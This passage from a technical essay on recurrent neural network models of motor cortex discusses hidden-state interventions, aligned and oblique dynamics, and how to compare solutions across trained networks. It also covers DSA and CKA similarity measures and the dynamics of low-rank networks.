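These replies are persuasive for velocity estimates and remembered targets, but much less so for x₂, because the critics' description of it is complete. By Mangalam's own standard of evidence, removing or modifying a signal should impair behavior in the specific way the theory predicts. He says that studies of brains rarely meet this standard. Researchers can at least try to meet it in an artificial network, because they can change any of its states.

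### Ways to change a hidden state

The simplest intervention is to remove one direction from the activity. If u is a direction of length 1 and r̄ is the average state, the new state is

r′ = r − u [u · (r − r̄)]

This sets the component along u to its average value and leaves everything else unchanged. Using the average is safer than using zero, because a unit whose activity normally ranges from 4 to 6 may never be near zero.

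The effect of removing a component from a recurrent network also depends on when and how often we remove it. Removing x₂ from the oscillator once, when its state is (1, 0), has no effect because x₂ is already zero. Doing so a quarter of a cycle later, when the state is (0, 1), stops the oscillation permanently. In a larger network, other units may restore the missing component within a few steps. Researchers therefore have to remove it at every step to test whether the network can work without it.

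Choosing u is hard because a probe's weights don't necessarily point in the direction in which the activity changes with the variable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a probe may give a large weight to a channel that contains only noise, because subtracting that channel removes noise from another. Suppose one unit's activity is s + m, where m is unrelated noise, and another's is just m. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when s rises by 1, only the first unit changes. If we move the state along the probe's direction until the probe's output rises by 1, the first unit rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5. A circuit that receives input only from the first unit would get half of the intended change.

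Researchers can also push the state along the readout or at right angles to it. It helps to try both because the effects can differ. In networks that generated cycling movements, pushes along a muscle readout caused a large but brief error, while pushes within the main ellipse permanently shifted the rhythm.

Swapping states between conditions tests content more directly. A researcher takes the component along u from a donor state, such as one recorded during a faster movement, and puts it into the current state:

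r′ = r + u (u · r_donor − u · r)

If u encodes speed and the network uses it, the movement should speed up by the right amount. Swapping the entire hidden state would prove much less, because the network would just continue the donor's movement.

All of these interventions need controls, and the usual one is a push of the same size in a random direction. In a network of 200 units, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 0.07 along any given direction, so the push barely moves the activity along the readout direction or any other important one. Having a larger effect than a random push is therefore an easy test to pass. A stricter control would use random directions within the subspace that the activity normally occupies, or the direction of another variable that explains as much variance. Researchers can also fit a probe to shuffled labels and intervene along its direction,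 to check that the fitting procedure doesn't favor influential directions regardless of the labels.

### States the network never visits

An intervention can push the network into a state that never occurs during the task, and its response there may reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose the copied unit x₃ does connect to the output, but only through a unit that stays silent until x₃ exceeds 2. During the task, x₃ stays between −1 and 1, so this connection is never active. If we push x₃ to 3, the output changes, and we might wrongly conclude that the network uses the copy. A large push can also hide a real effect. If it drives the receiving units to their maximum output, pushing harder will seem to change nothing further, even though small changes matter during the task.

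Swaps can still produce a state outside the network's normal activity, because components that each occur normally may not occur together. If the oscillator's normal states lie on a circle of radius 1, putting the x₂ of state (0, 1) into state (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

Researchers can reduce the risk by testing pushes of several sizes, choosing donors similar to the current state, and measuring how far the new state is from the nearest recorded one. If the network is noisy, they can also use its natural errors. Pohl and colleagues describe studies in which researchers hold a stimulus fixed and test whether random variation in neural activity predicts mistakes in behavior. This variation stays within the normal range, but a correlation with mistakes is weaker evidence of a cause than the result of an intervention.

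### Aligned and oblique dynamics

How a network responds to a push also depends on where its output sits relative to its largest activity. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, showed that the size of the readout weights can determine this. For a single output z with readout weights w, they write

z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the activity vector, and ρ is the correlation between them, or the cosine of the angle between them.

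The task fixes the output z, and the need for stable activity keeps ‖x‖ from becoming very small, so the correlation ρ has to be smaller when the readout weights w are larger. If z is 1 and ‖x‖ is 10, for example, weights of length 0.2 require a correlation of 0.5, while weights of length 5 require only 0.02. With small weights, the largest patterns of activity have to produce the output, which Schuessler and colleagues call aligned. They use the term oblique for networks with large weights, where the largest patterns have to stay nearly at right angles to the readout to keep the output from being far too big.

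They first trained networks on a simplified cycling task, in which two outputs had to rotate clockwise or counterclockwise depending on a brief input. In an aligned network, the two largest principal components of the activity reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99. In an oblique network, the top two gave an R² of 0.005, and exceeding 0.9 took eight components. Yet the activity had similar dimensionality in both networks, with four components accounting for 90% of the variance in the aligned network and five in the oblique one.

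A researcher who plotted only the two largest components of the oblique network's activity would therefore see almost nothing of its behavior. The plot could even be misleading, because when the outputs rotated in opposite directions, the largest components rotated in the same direction, as they do in monkeys' motor cortex. The opposite rotations that drive the output appeared only in smaller components.

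Across five tasks, networks that started with large readout weights became oblique and those that started with small ones became aligned. Training changed the weights, but a difference in size remained. According to Schuessler and colleagues, standard software starts with large readout weights, so many published networks may be oblique only because they used the default. The networks had to be trained with noise, because without it large weights can lead to unstable solutions that are neither oblique nor aligned. Some differences between the two kinds of network were weaker when the recurrent connections started small.

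Schuessler and colleagues pushed each network's state once, by the same amount, along either the readout or the largest components, then let the network run. In the aligned cycling network, both pushes had lasting effects. In the oblique one, a push along the readout sent the output to about 80, far beyond its usual oscillation, but the network soon returned to the correct rhythm. A push along the largest component had a smaller immediate effect but permanently shifted the timing.

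To measure only the lasting damage, the researchers excluded the period just after the push. Averaged over many pushes, aligned networks were about equally vulnerable along the readout and along the largest components, while oblique networks were much less vulnerable along the readout. Whether changing the state changes behavior can therefore depend on when we measure the behavior. In oblique networks, measuring only the immediate output would single out the readout direction, while measuring only the later movement would single out the largest components.

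The explanation is a feedback loop that oblique networks learn during training. Large readout weights amplify noise along the readout, so training with noise gradually builds connections that suppress it. Noise along the readout ended up smaller than noise in random directions in oblique networks, but larger in aligned networks, because the recurrent connections that sustain the main activity in aligned networks also amplify noise along that activity.

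A network can have low variance along its readout without being robust. In the oscillator whose second unit is ten times as active as its first, the readout direction accounts for only 1% of the variance. Yet a push of size 1 along that direction can permanently double the size of the oscillation, while the same push to the dominant unit changes the size by at most 10%. Nothing in that oscillator suppresses errors, so researchers have to test for robustness separately.

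Schuessler and colleagues also analyzed recordings from monkeys. They divided the number of components needed to reconstruct hand or cursor velocity by the number needed to capture 90% of the neural variance. A higher ratio means more oblique activity.

| Data | Correlation with readout | Ratio of components |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Reaching to random targets or through a maze | 0.13 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
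| Controlling a cursor by brain activity | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.06 (two largest datasets) |

Cycling looks the most oblique, but its ratio is well below the oblique network's 1.6 (8/5). The cycling data were also averaged over many trials, whereas the other data came from single trials. Noise in single trials increases the number of components needed to capture 90% of the variance, which lowers the ratio. The low ratio for cursor control is less surprising, because the experimenters chose the readout and usually placed it among the largest components. Schuessler and colleagues therefore report an ordering of the datasets rather than two distinct kinds.

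### Does a network use the energy it contains?

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) used swaps to test whether networks that predict physical systems rely on conserved quantities, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Their main example was a feedforward network that received the pendulum's angle and velocity and predicted what both would be a moment later. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's hidden layer with an R² of 1.00.

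The researchers then replaced the state's component along the probe's direction with the same component from a donor state and ran the network for one step. They expected that if the network used energy, the change in its prediction would follow the difference in energy between the two states. The correlation was −0.01, and the effect was no larger than when they used a random direction.

Next, they froze the hidden layer and trained a new output on it to predict the highest angle the pendulum would reach, which depends only on its energy. The same swaps now changed this output almost exactly as expected, with a correlation of 0.97.

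None of the networks controlled a movement, and most were not recurrent. The only recurrent type was a GRU (gated recurrent unit) network, which received a short history of the pendulum instead of a single state. Its results were similar, with an R² of 0.98 for the probe and correlations of 0.02 for its own prediction and 0.79 for the added output. A pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters showed the same pattern for kinetic energy, with correlations of 0.06 for its own prediction and 0.85 for the added output.

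Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity, but their pendulum evidence supports a narrower claim, because the original network did not change and only the added output used the energy. Connecting an output to the oscillator's copied unit would likewise give the copy a user without changing it. This fits the view of Baker and colleagues that use is always relative to a user.

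The negative result is also limited because a correlation across many states can miss some of the ways a network might use energy. If a network used energy to set the pendulum's speed, extra energy would raise the predicted velocity when the pendulum swings one way and lower it when it swings the other, and the two effects would cancel. The direction of the probe's weights may also differ from the direction in which the activity changes with energy.

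Redundancy can also hide a network's use of a variable. When Liao and Cao widened a network from 16 to 64 units, the correlation for an output that did depend on energy fell from 0.70 to 0.19, although the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the drop to copies of the information in other directions, which the swap doesn't change. So in a large network, a weak response to changing a single direction is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the variable.

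One of their other results needs checking. For linear momentum, they report a correlation of −1.02, which is impossible.

Their final experiment links a network's use of a quantity to its errors. They took twelve networks trained on a task that allowed a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but on unfamiliar data six of them had an accuracy of only 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00. The swap-based measure separated the two groups, which the probe could not do. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.97, though this mostly reflects the large gap between the groups. The swaps didn't trace any individual mistake to a wrong value in the hidden state.

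## Do different networks trained on one task find the same solution?

Only six of Liao and Cao's last twelve networks still worked on unfamiliar data, so a researcher's conclusion from studying just one would have depended on which one they chose. A mechanism found in a single trained network may not apply to others, since another network may reach the same error in a different way.

Variation between networks also matters for comparisons with the brain. If every network trained on a task develops the same property, the task may require it, so finding that property in motor cortex is weak evidence about how the cortex is wired. Finding a property that only some networks develop could help narrow down the possible circuits, but a match with one network might also be a coincidence.

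### Comparing the shape of the activity

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because unit 17 of one has no particular counterpart in the other. Canonical correlation analysis instead finds weighted sums of each network's activity that correlate as strongly as possible with each other. A common variant, SVCCA, first keeps only the largest principal components, which account for about 95% of each network's variance. The distance between the networks is then 1 minus the average correlation.

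Centered kernel alignment (CKA) keeps all the components but gives the larger ones more weight. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activity, with a row for each moment, a column for each unit, and each unit's average subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the activity is identical.

The two versions of the two-unit oscillator have canonical correlations of exactly 1, but their CKA is 0.71 because one version's second unit is ten times as active. SVCCA would drop that version's first unit before comparing them, since it has 1% of the variance, even though it produces the output.

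Neither measure accounts for how one state leads to the next. Compare the oscillator with a network that has a limit cycle of radius 1 and the same frequency. If both states go around that circle in step, both measures equal 1. If we then push each state out to a radius of 2, the oscillator stays at that radius, while the other network returns to radius 1.

### Comparing the dynamics

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared networks' dynamics by reducing each network to a graph of its fixed points. For networks that remember pulses, they started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting table of probabilities describes how the network moves between memories, regardless of where the fixed points are in state space.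 They used the difference between two networks' tables as the distance between the networks.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, needs only recorded activity, so it also works on brains. It first stacks each state with several earlier ones:

s(t) = (x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−p))

It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next stacked state, s(t+1) ≈ A s(t), and compares the matrices of the two systems:

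d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

C ranges over all rotations and reflections, so the distance doesn't depend on the directions of the axes.

The delays supply information that a single measurement may lack. For example, predicting the oscillator's next output requires both its present and previous outputs. With 10-millisecond steps, the exact relation is z(t+1) = 1.984 z(t) − z(t−1). Adding delays can also make a nonlinear system's behavior approximately linear.

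In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested DSA on cognitive tasks. They expected that the more parts of a compound task a network had practiced, the more its dynamics would resemble those of a network trained on the whole task. DSA gave the expected order, while CKA and another geometric measure did not. On simulated signals with added noise, DSA's advantage was slight.

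DSA can still rate equivalent systems as different, or different systems as equivalent. Rotations and reflections can't stretch an axis, so if we apply the formula directly to the matrices of the two oscillators, the smallest distance is about 9b, more than six times the size of the first matrix. Rescaling the activity to equal variance removes this difference, and the version of DSA in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) rescales as part of the fit. But rescaling can't undo a curved change of coordinates.

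Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, tested DSA on the logistic map, in which a number x becomes kx(1 − x) at each step. They relabeled every state x as x + θ sin(πx), which changes the names of the states but not the rule that connects them. DSA did not reliably recognize the relabeled systems as equivalent. Their proposed alternative did, but they had given it a family of relabelings that included the correct one. For two trained networks, nobody knows which family to search. Godara and colleagues also point to systems that are not equivalent even though their exact linear descriptions match after a rotation, so a small DSA distance doesn't guarantee that two networks perform the same computation.

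Inputs are a further difficulty for networks that control a body. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues note that DSA does not account for the effect of inputs on the dynamics, so it could rate two identical arm controllers as different if they receive different feedback. DSA also uses only recorded activity, so it would give the oscillator and the limit-cycle network a distance of zero unless the recordings included disturbances.

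### 2,880 networks for each task

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each task, using 30 random seeds for each of 96 configurations. The configurations were every combination of four architectures (the standard recurrent network and three gated designs), two activation functions (ReLU and tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1), three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

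One of the three tasks, sine-wave generation, was motor-like. The other two were remembering the last pulse on each of three inputs, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other.

On the sine-wave task, one gated design did not train well with ReLU, leaving 84 configurations. SVCCA separated the remaining networks by architecture and activation function, so the shape of their activity depended on design choices unrelated to the task. Their dynamics were much more alike. For each commanded frequency, each network had a single fixed point with one slightly unstable pair of oscillatory eigenvalues, whose frequency was close to the commanded one. Sussillo and Barak's single generator had worked the same way. The graphs of fixed points did not differ systematically between architectures or activation functions.

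The shared eigenvalues are better evidence of a common mechanism than the shared graphs. With one fixed point per frequency, the graph only shows which fixed points are neighbors, so any network whose fixed point moves smoothly as the command changes will produce nearly the same chain. The eigenvalues could more easily have differed, because a limit cycle can surround either a stable or an unstable fixed point.

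On the pulse-memory task, the networks again differed in geometry but had very similar graphs. However, the comparison excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10% of the total but are the most likely to have found another solution.

The networks' solutions differed more on the adding task. All the designs stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points, but the graphs differed between activation functions. Standard networks added up the input with a single slow pattern of activity, while gated networks used many.

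On this task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used geometric measures to compare the activity of trained and untrained standard networks given the same inputs. By these measures, trained ReLU networks were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high canonical correlation between a network and motor cortex may therefore depend partly on the network's activation function, whether or not the network has been trained.

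### What controls the variety

Networks trained with different learning rules also have similar fixed points, at least in decision tasks. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, analyzed 1,920 networks trained with four learning rules, including backpropagation through time and a genetic algorithm that keeps the best networks and randomly changes their weights. As the number of inputs the network had to choose between increased from two to six, the geometry separated more by learning rule, from 0.10 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means perfect separation. The score for fixed-point structure stayed near 0. In the simplest task, however, the fixed points changed with the amount of noise in the input, a detail that papers rarely discuss.

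Other researchers found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) presents tasks on which networks with identical settings reach solutions that fall into a handful of qualitatively different classes. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what determines how much solutions vary. The 2025 version of the study compares the behavior, dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, of which only sine-wave generation is motor-like.

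Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights more different. Training that reshapes a network's internal activity more strongly, which Clark and colleagues controlled through γ, had the same effect. A hard task probably leaves fewer ways for the state to evolve that solve it, while many sets of weights can still produce each of them. Larger networks and penalties that simplify the connections reduced the differences between networks at all three levels.

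These results help reconcile the earlier studies, because how similar the networks' solutions are depends on the task and the training settings. Researchers therefore partly control this similarity. If a penalty makes 50 networks alike, their similarity is evidence about the penalty as well as the task.

### Several ways to switch a rhythm

Networks trained on a more complicated rhythm task developed clearly different mechanisms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four frequency bands: theta (from 4 Hz), alpha (from 8 Hz), beta (from 14 Hz) and gamma (30 to 50 Hz). A brief pulse selected the band, and the network then had to sustain the rhythm without input for about four seconds. The task is motor-like because the network generates a rhythm, although most of these frequencies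 are too fast for moving a limb.

The output was the unweighted average of all the units' rates, so when a network switches from alpha to beta, the alpha rhythm has to disappear from this average. In 7 of the 20 networks, the units' alpha oscillations largely died away. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at alpha frequencies but out of step, so they canceled out in the average. In one of these 13 networks, the units' alpha oscillations almost doubled in size on average, yet the alpha oscillation left in the output was 0.02% as large as the average unit's.

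The canceled rhythm lies in the null space of the readout. A probe could therefore detect alpha activity during beta output in some networks but not in others that perform equally well. Yamaguti and Nakamura attribute this variation between networks to their training error, which depended only on how the output's power was distributed across frequencies. Training networks to match a fully specified waveform would constrain the output more tightly, but rhythms could still cancel because the error would still depend only on the output.

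A network that used mostly the same units for both rhythms switched between beta and gamma in another way. The average activity of all its units shifted, which moved the state close to a different fixed point. One fixed point had an unstable pair of eigenvalues at 27.7 Hz, in the beta band, and the other had one at 34.4 Hz, in the gamma band. As in the sine-wave generator, the shift changes the slopes of the activation functions. Yamaguti and Nakamura did this fixed-point analysis on only one example network.

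Some properties recurred in all or most of the 20 networks. Each unit could learn its own time constant, and the high-frequency rhythms depended on a small group of fast units. When Yamaguti and Nakamura froze the fastest 10% of units at their average activity, beta and gamma power fell to essentially zero in the typical network. Freezing the slowest 10% left 79% of beta power and 96% of gamma power. In all 20 networks, the connections among the fast units were stronger than those among the slow ones.

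### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Training more networks can't reveal a solution that the training procedure avoids. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for such solutions by penalizing similarity to a network they had already trained. The new network minimizes

task error + λS

where S is the share of the first network's output-null activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's output-null activity. Both networks must produce the same output, so the penalty has to leave out the activity that drives it. The direction of the prediction matters too. If the penalty applied to predicting the new network from the old one, the new network could keep the old solution and hide it among large amounts of irrelevant activity.

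Forty ordinary networks trained to add up one of two noisy inputs all stored the total along lines of approximate fixed points, despite having different random seeds and starting connection strengths. The penalized networks stored it in changing, oscillating activity instead. They still had fixed points, but these were unstable and didn't directly hold the total. On the pulse-memory task, the alternative networks remembered the pulses without using stable fixed points. Linear probes recovered some task variables less well from the alternative networks, but these networks performed better in some difficult conditions outside the training range.

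This result shows that networks can do memory and adding tasks without the fixed points that recur across thousands of ordinary networks. For these tasks, at least, the agreement reflects what the usual training methods tend to produce. None of the tasks was motor-like, so the result doesn't show whether a sine-wave generator could work without its usual unstable fixed point, but the same method could be used to find out.

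### What efficiency and robustness select

A brain is subject to different pressures from a network trained by gradient descent. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied these pressures in a linear network that has to reproduce a number z after a delay τ (measured in units of the network's time constant). Among all the networks that succeed, they looked for those that minimize

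∫‖x(t)‖² dt + λ(‖J‖² + ‖B‖²)

averaged over stimuli. The first term is the cost of activity, and the second is the cost of large recurrent and input weights.

When weights are heavily penalized, the best network holds the number in a single persistent pattern aligned with the readout, which resembles what ordinary training finds. When activity is heavily penalized, the best networks resemble a chain, in which a small signal passes through many directions of state space and grows until it reaches the readout at the right moment. The activity penalty can't fall below τ/N, where N is the number of units, so a larger network can work with less activity.

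Low activity makes the memory fragile. Let q(t) list how much the final output changes for a small push to each unit at time t. In a linear network without further input, the final output is q(t)·x(t) at every moment of the delay. For a stimulus of 1 this product must be 1, so the lengths of q and x must multiply to at least 1. Adding up over the delay gives

∫‖x‖² dt × ∫‖q‖² dt ≥ τ²

For example, if the state has length 0.1, q must have length at least 10. A push of 0.01 in the worst direction then changes the output by at least 0.1, or 10% of the stimulus. Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in nonlinear networks, though the exact inequality no longer holds.

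The recall task is not motor-like, but they also modeled part of the motor cortex of mice that had to remember a left or right cue and respond after a go signal. The networks learned to reproduce one weighted sum of the recorded activity up to just after the go signal. Networks with an intermediate balance between the two penalties best predicted how this sum continued. When weights were penalized too heavily, the sum did not decay, and when activity was penalized too heavily, it decayed too quickly. As the penalty on activity increased, pushes along directions with little variance became more likely to flip the network's choice, as researchers had found in the mice.

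In Sussillo and colleagues' muscle-activity networks, penalties that favored simple dynamics made the activity more like that of motor cortex. Results from the mouse model suggest that such a preference can be too strong. The two comparisons used different penalties, tasks and animals, so they don't establish how strong the preference should be in general.

### Reward or supervised error?

In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol and colleagues trained recurrent networks to control a model of a monkey's arm, some with supervised learning and some with reinforcement learning. They compared the networks' activity with recordings of motor cortex neurons during the same movements. Only the networks trained with reinforcement learning matched the recordings in both geometry and dynamics, and this match depended on the simulated arm having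 realistic mechanical properties.

The reward-trained networks operated near the "edge of chaos", the boundary between small differences in activity fading and growing. They also adapted to a disturbance of the movement much as monkeys did, whereas the supervised networks did not. This behavioral similarity strengthens the case because it doesn't depend on a measure of neural similarity.

Evidence from decision tasks is mixed. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, found that reward-trained networks combined stable fixed points with oscillating states, while supervised networks relied almost entirely on fixed points. But when McMahan and colleagues compared learning rules, one that adjusts the weights using only each trial's overall error, much like a reward, led to the same fixed-point structure as backpropagation.

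Reinforcement learning changes the range of movements a network produces during training as well as the teaching signal. A network that learns from reward has to try varied commands, so it produces many movements that a network guided by exact corrections may never make. This wider range could account for some of the reward-trained network's resemblance to motor cortex.

### Practice before the task

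Bu and colleagues tested the effect of training on a wider range of movements, using supervised learning alone. They pretrained networks of 100 units to move a simulated six-muscle arm between many pairs of points, then compared them with networks trained only on the standard laboratory task of reaching from a center to one of eight targets. The pretrained networks could perform the standard task without further training.

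On this task, the pretrained networks matched recordings from two monkeys more closely than the networks trained only on center-out reaching, by both canonical correlation and DSA. The average DSA distance, expressed here as a fraction of the combined size of the two matrices, was 0.045 for the pretrained networks and 0.076 for the others. All the networks matched the recordings well in the first three canonical dimensions, and the benefit of pretraining appeared only from the fourth onwards.

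Within the pretrained group, the distance fell from 0.052 to 0.032 as the grid of practice points became denser. Bu and colleagues attribute the drop to denser recurrent connections, but their labels "dense" and "sparse" describe the practice points. More varied practice is the simpler explanation, and it would also explain why networks trained on 12 versions of the center-out task matched better than those trained on one.

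Pretrained networks were also closer to the monkey data on a task with a continuous series of random targets, although those data came from a single session with 61 recorded units. When two targets appeared together and the arm had to reach them in sequence, networks trained from scratch were closer. Bu and colleagues suggest that motor cortex plans the two reaches as one unit, which practice on single reaches doesn't teach. But they froze the pretrained networks' recurrent connections and adjusted only the network that processes the task instructions, so the reversal might disappear if the recurrent connections could also learn.

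These networks learned from supervised errors, so a close match to motor cortex doesn't seem to require reward. Bu et al. and Codol et al. used different networks and comparisons, so we can't tell from their scores whether the training method or the range of movements practiced matters more. An experiment could separate the two by training reward-based and supervised networks on the same range of movements.

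### What is safe to generalize

The best-supported generalization among motor-like tasks is about generating sine waves. Networks that learn to produce a sine wave at a commanded frequency usually have a fixed point inside the loop their state traces, and one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues at that point approximately sets the frequency. This held across four architectures, two activation functions and a range of sizes. These networks were trained with gradients to copy a target, so the result may not extend to networks trained with reward or connected to a body.

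The arrangement of states, the tuning of individual units and the share of variance that a signal accounts for are much less safe to generalize. They can change with the activation function or with the size of the readout weights, which can determine whether the solution to a task is aligned or oblique. An account of how a network switches between rhythms is also unsafe to generalize from one training run.

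Researchers can calculate the minimum number of networks to train. If 35% of networks use a second mechanism, as in the switch from alpha to beta, a sample of five will include none of them about 12% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a mechanism that only 10% of networks use, a researcher needs 29 networks. These numbers apply to one training procedure, and the adding task, where 40 networks all used the same mechanism, shows why using one procedure isn't enough. Researchers should also vary the procedure, for example by changing the penalties, the noise or the training signal, before concluding that a task requires a particular mechanism.

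## Can features and dynamics be described together?

A probe finds a named variable in the hidden state but doesn't show how that variable will change. Fixed-point analysis does show how the state changes, but in terms of hundreds of unnamed unit activities. In the two-unit oscillator we had both, because each unit followed a meaningful variable and the equations were short. For larger networks, researchers look for a few weighted sums of unit activities that follow meaningful variables and can be described by short equations.

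### Low-rank networks

Such sums are easiest to find when the connection matrix J has a simple form. Suppose that

J = (m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ)/N

Each m and n is a list of N numbers, one per unit. The entry of m₁n₁ᵀ in row i and column k is the i-th number of m₁ times the k-th number of n₁. If none of the R products is redundant, R is the rank of J. Researchers call the network low-rank when R is much smaller than N. With 200 units and a rank of two, 800 numbers determine all 40,000 connections.

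*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) studied networks whose connections are the sum of a random part and a low-rank part. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) left out the random part, which allows a short derivation.

The recurrent input to the units is

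J r = m₁(n₁·r)/N + m₂(n₂·r)/N + …

so it always lies along the m vectors. Without external input, activation in any other direction decays with the time constant τ. For a rank of two, this soon leaves

x = κ₁m₁ + κ₂m₂

The coefficients κ₁ and κ₂ are the latent variables. Substituting this into the network equation and comparing the coefficients of m₁ gives

τ dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + (1/N) Σᵢ n₁ᵢ h(κ₁m₁ᵢ + κ₂m₂ᵢ)

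The equation for κ₂ is the same with n₂ in place of n₁. Two equations now describe the whole network, however many units it has. (Each external input adds one more latent variable, which simply follows that input with a lag.)

If h(x) = x, the sum depends only on the overlaps between the vectors, such as o₁₂ = n₁·m₂/N:

τ dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + o₁₁κ₁ + o₁₂κ₂

τ dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + o₂₁κ₁ + o₂₂κ₂

Take the overlap matrix

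(1, −w)

(w, 1)

The ones cancel the leak, leaving dκ₁/dt = −(w/τ)κ₂ and dκ₂/dt = (w/τ)κ₁. The latent variables oscillate at a frequency of w/(2πτ). With τ = 50 milliseconds and w = 0.628, the frequency is 2 Hz and the equations are those of the two-unit oscillator. To build it from 200 units, we can choose any m₁ and m₂ at right angles, each with a squared length of N, and set n₁ = m₁ − w m₂ and n₂ = w m₁ + m₂.

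The m vectors are the directions in which the hidden state changes when a latent variable changes. The n vectors are the weights with which the network reads its own activity, so they resemble probes that the network itself uses. A unit with large entries in the m vectors and zeros in the n vectors follows the latent variables without influencing them, as the oscillator's copied unit does.

But J alone does not determine how we should label the latent variables. If we rotate the axes of the (κ₁, κ₂) plane by 30 degrees, along with the m and n vectors, J and the oscillator's equations stay the same. Only the readout distinguishes one axis. If z = κ₁, then κ₁ is the output and κ₂ is proportional to its velocity. The features of a sparse autoencoder had the same ambiguity, but here we at least know how the whole plane evolves.

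### Tuning as a mixture

Each unit's activation is a mixture of the latent variables:

xᵢ = m₁ᵢκ₁ + m₂ᵢκ₂

In the example, a unit with m₁ᵢ = 0 follows the output's velocity, and a unit with m₂ᵢ = 0 follows the output itself. Most units follow neither exactly, but all obey the same two equations.

The same mixing can produce tuning that looks unstable. Suppose the oscillator starts a reach in direction θ from κ₁ = cos θ and κ₂ = sin θ. Then

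xᵢ(t) = Aᵢ cos(θ − φᵢ + bt)

where b = w/τ, and Aᵢ and φᵢ are the length and angle of the pair (m₁ᵢ, m₂ᵢ). At every moment the unit has perfect cosine tuning, but its preferred direction is φᵢ − bt, which turns by 72 degrees every 100 milliseconds.

If the network also has two latent variables that stay constant at cos θ and sin θ, each unit's tuning is the sum of a turning arrow and a fixed arrow. When both arrows start in the same direction, a unit with a turning arrow of length 2 and a fixed arrow of length 1 has reversed its preferred direction after 250 milliseconds. With the lengths swapped, the unit's preferred direction at that time is the same as at the start. In the reaching network of Michaels and colleagues, some units also inverted their tuning and others kept it, with no sign of two separate populations. A continuous spread of mixing weights across units would produce this result,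 but nobody has shown that their network works this way.

Latent variables with several frequencies also give units irregular time courses with more than one peak. In a simulation of 3,500 units by Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, a sudden constant input made some units more active and some less active, while the activity of others rose and fell. Yet the population's path stayed, on average, in the plane defined by the input weights and a single m vector. The random connections added activity outside this plane, and stronger random connections added more.

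### What a curved activation function adds

With a curved activation function, the overlaps no longer determine the latent equations by themselves. Beiran and colleagues show that the equations stay simple if the network is very large and the entries of its vectors come from a single Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + s(κ) O κ

Here κ is the list of latent variables, O is the overlap matrix, and s(κ) is the average slope of the activation function across the units. For tanh, s is 1 when the network is silent and falls as activity grows.

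Suppose the diagonal overlaps are 1.5 and the off-diagonal overlaps are −0.942 and 0.942, with τ still 50 milliseconds. Near the silent state, activity grows and rotates at 3 Hz. As activity grows, s falls to 1/1.5, where growth stops and leaves a stable limit cycle at 2 Hz. Linearization around the fixed point would overestimate the limit cycle's frequency by 50%. In this model, the two frequencies agree only when the diagonal overlaps are close to 1, so that the fixed point is only slightly unstable.

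If the off-diagonal overlaps are zero instead, the equations predict a ring of resting states, called a ring attractor. In simulations with a finite number of units, chance overlaps break up the ring, usually leaving two stable fixed points towards which the network's state slowly drifts. The trained memory network that Marraffa and colleagues reanalyzed drifted in a similar way.

A low-rank network can still have complicated dynamics. If its units all share one Gaussian distribution, it has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. But if the units belong to several populations with different distributions, a network of rank R can approximate any system of R variables, given enough populations. The proof does not give the number needed. Even when the dynamics of a rank-two network are complicated, we can still plot them in a plane.

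These methods also apply to networks trained without a rank constraint. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), a low-rank matrix can often replace the connections of a network trained on a behavioral task. In another example from the paper, a rank-two network is trained to remember pulses on two inputs, and its latent equations predict how an additional input changes its dynamics, which a list of decoded variables could not do.

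### When training produces order

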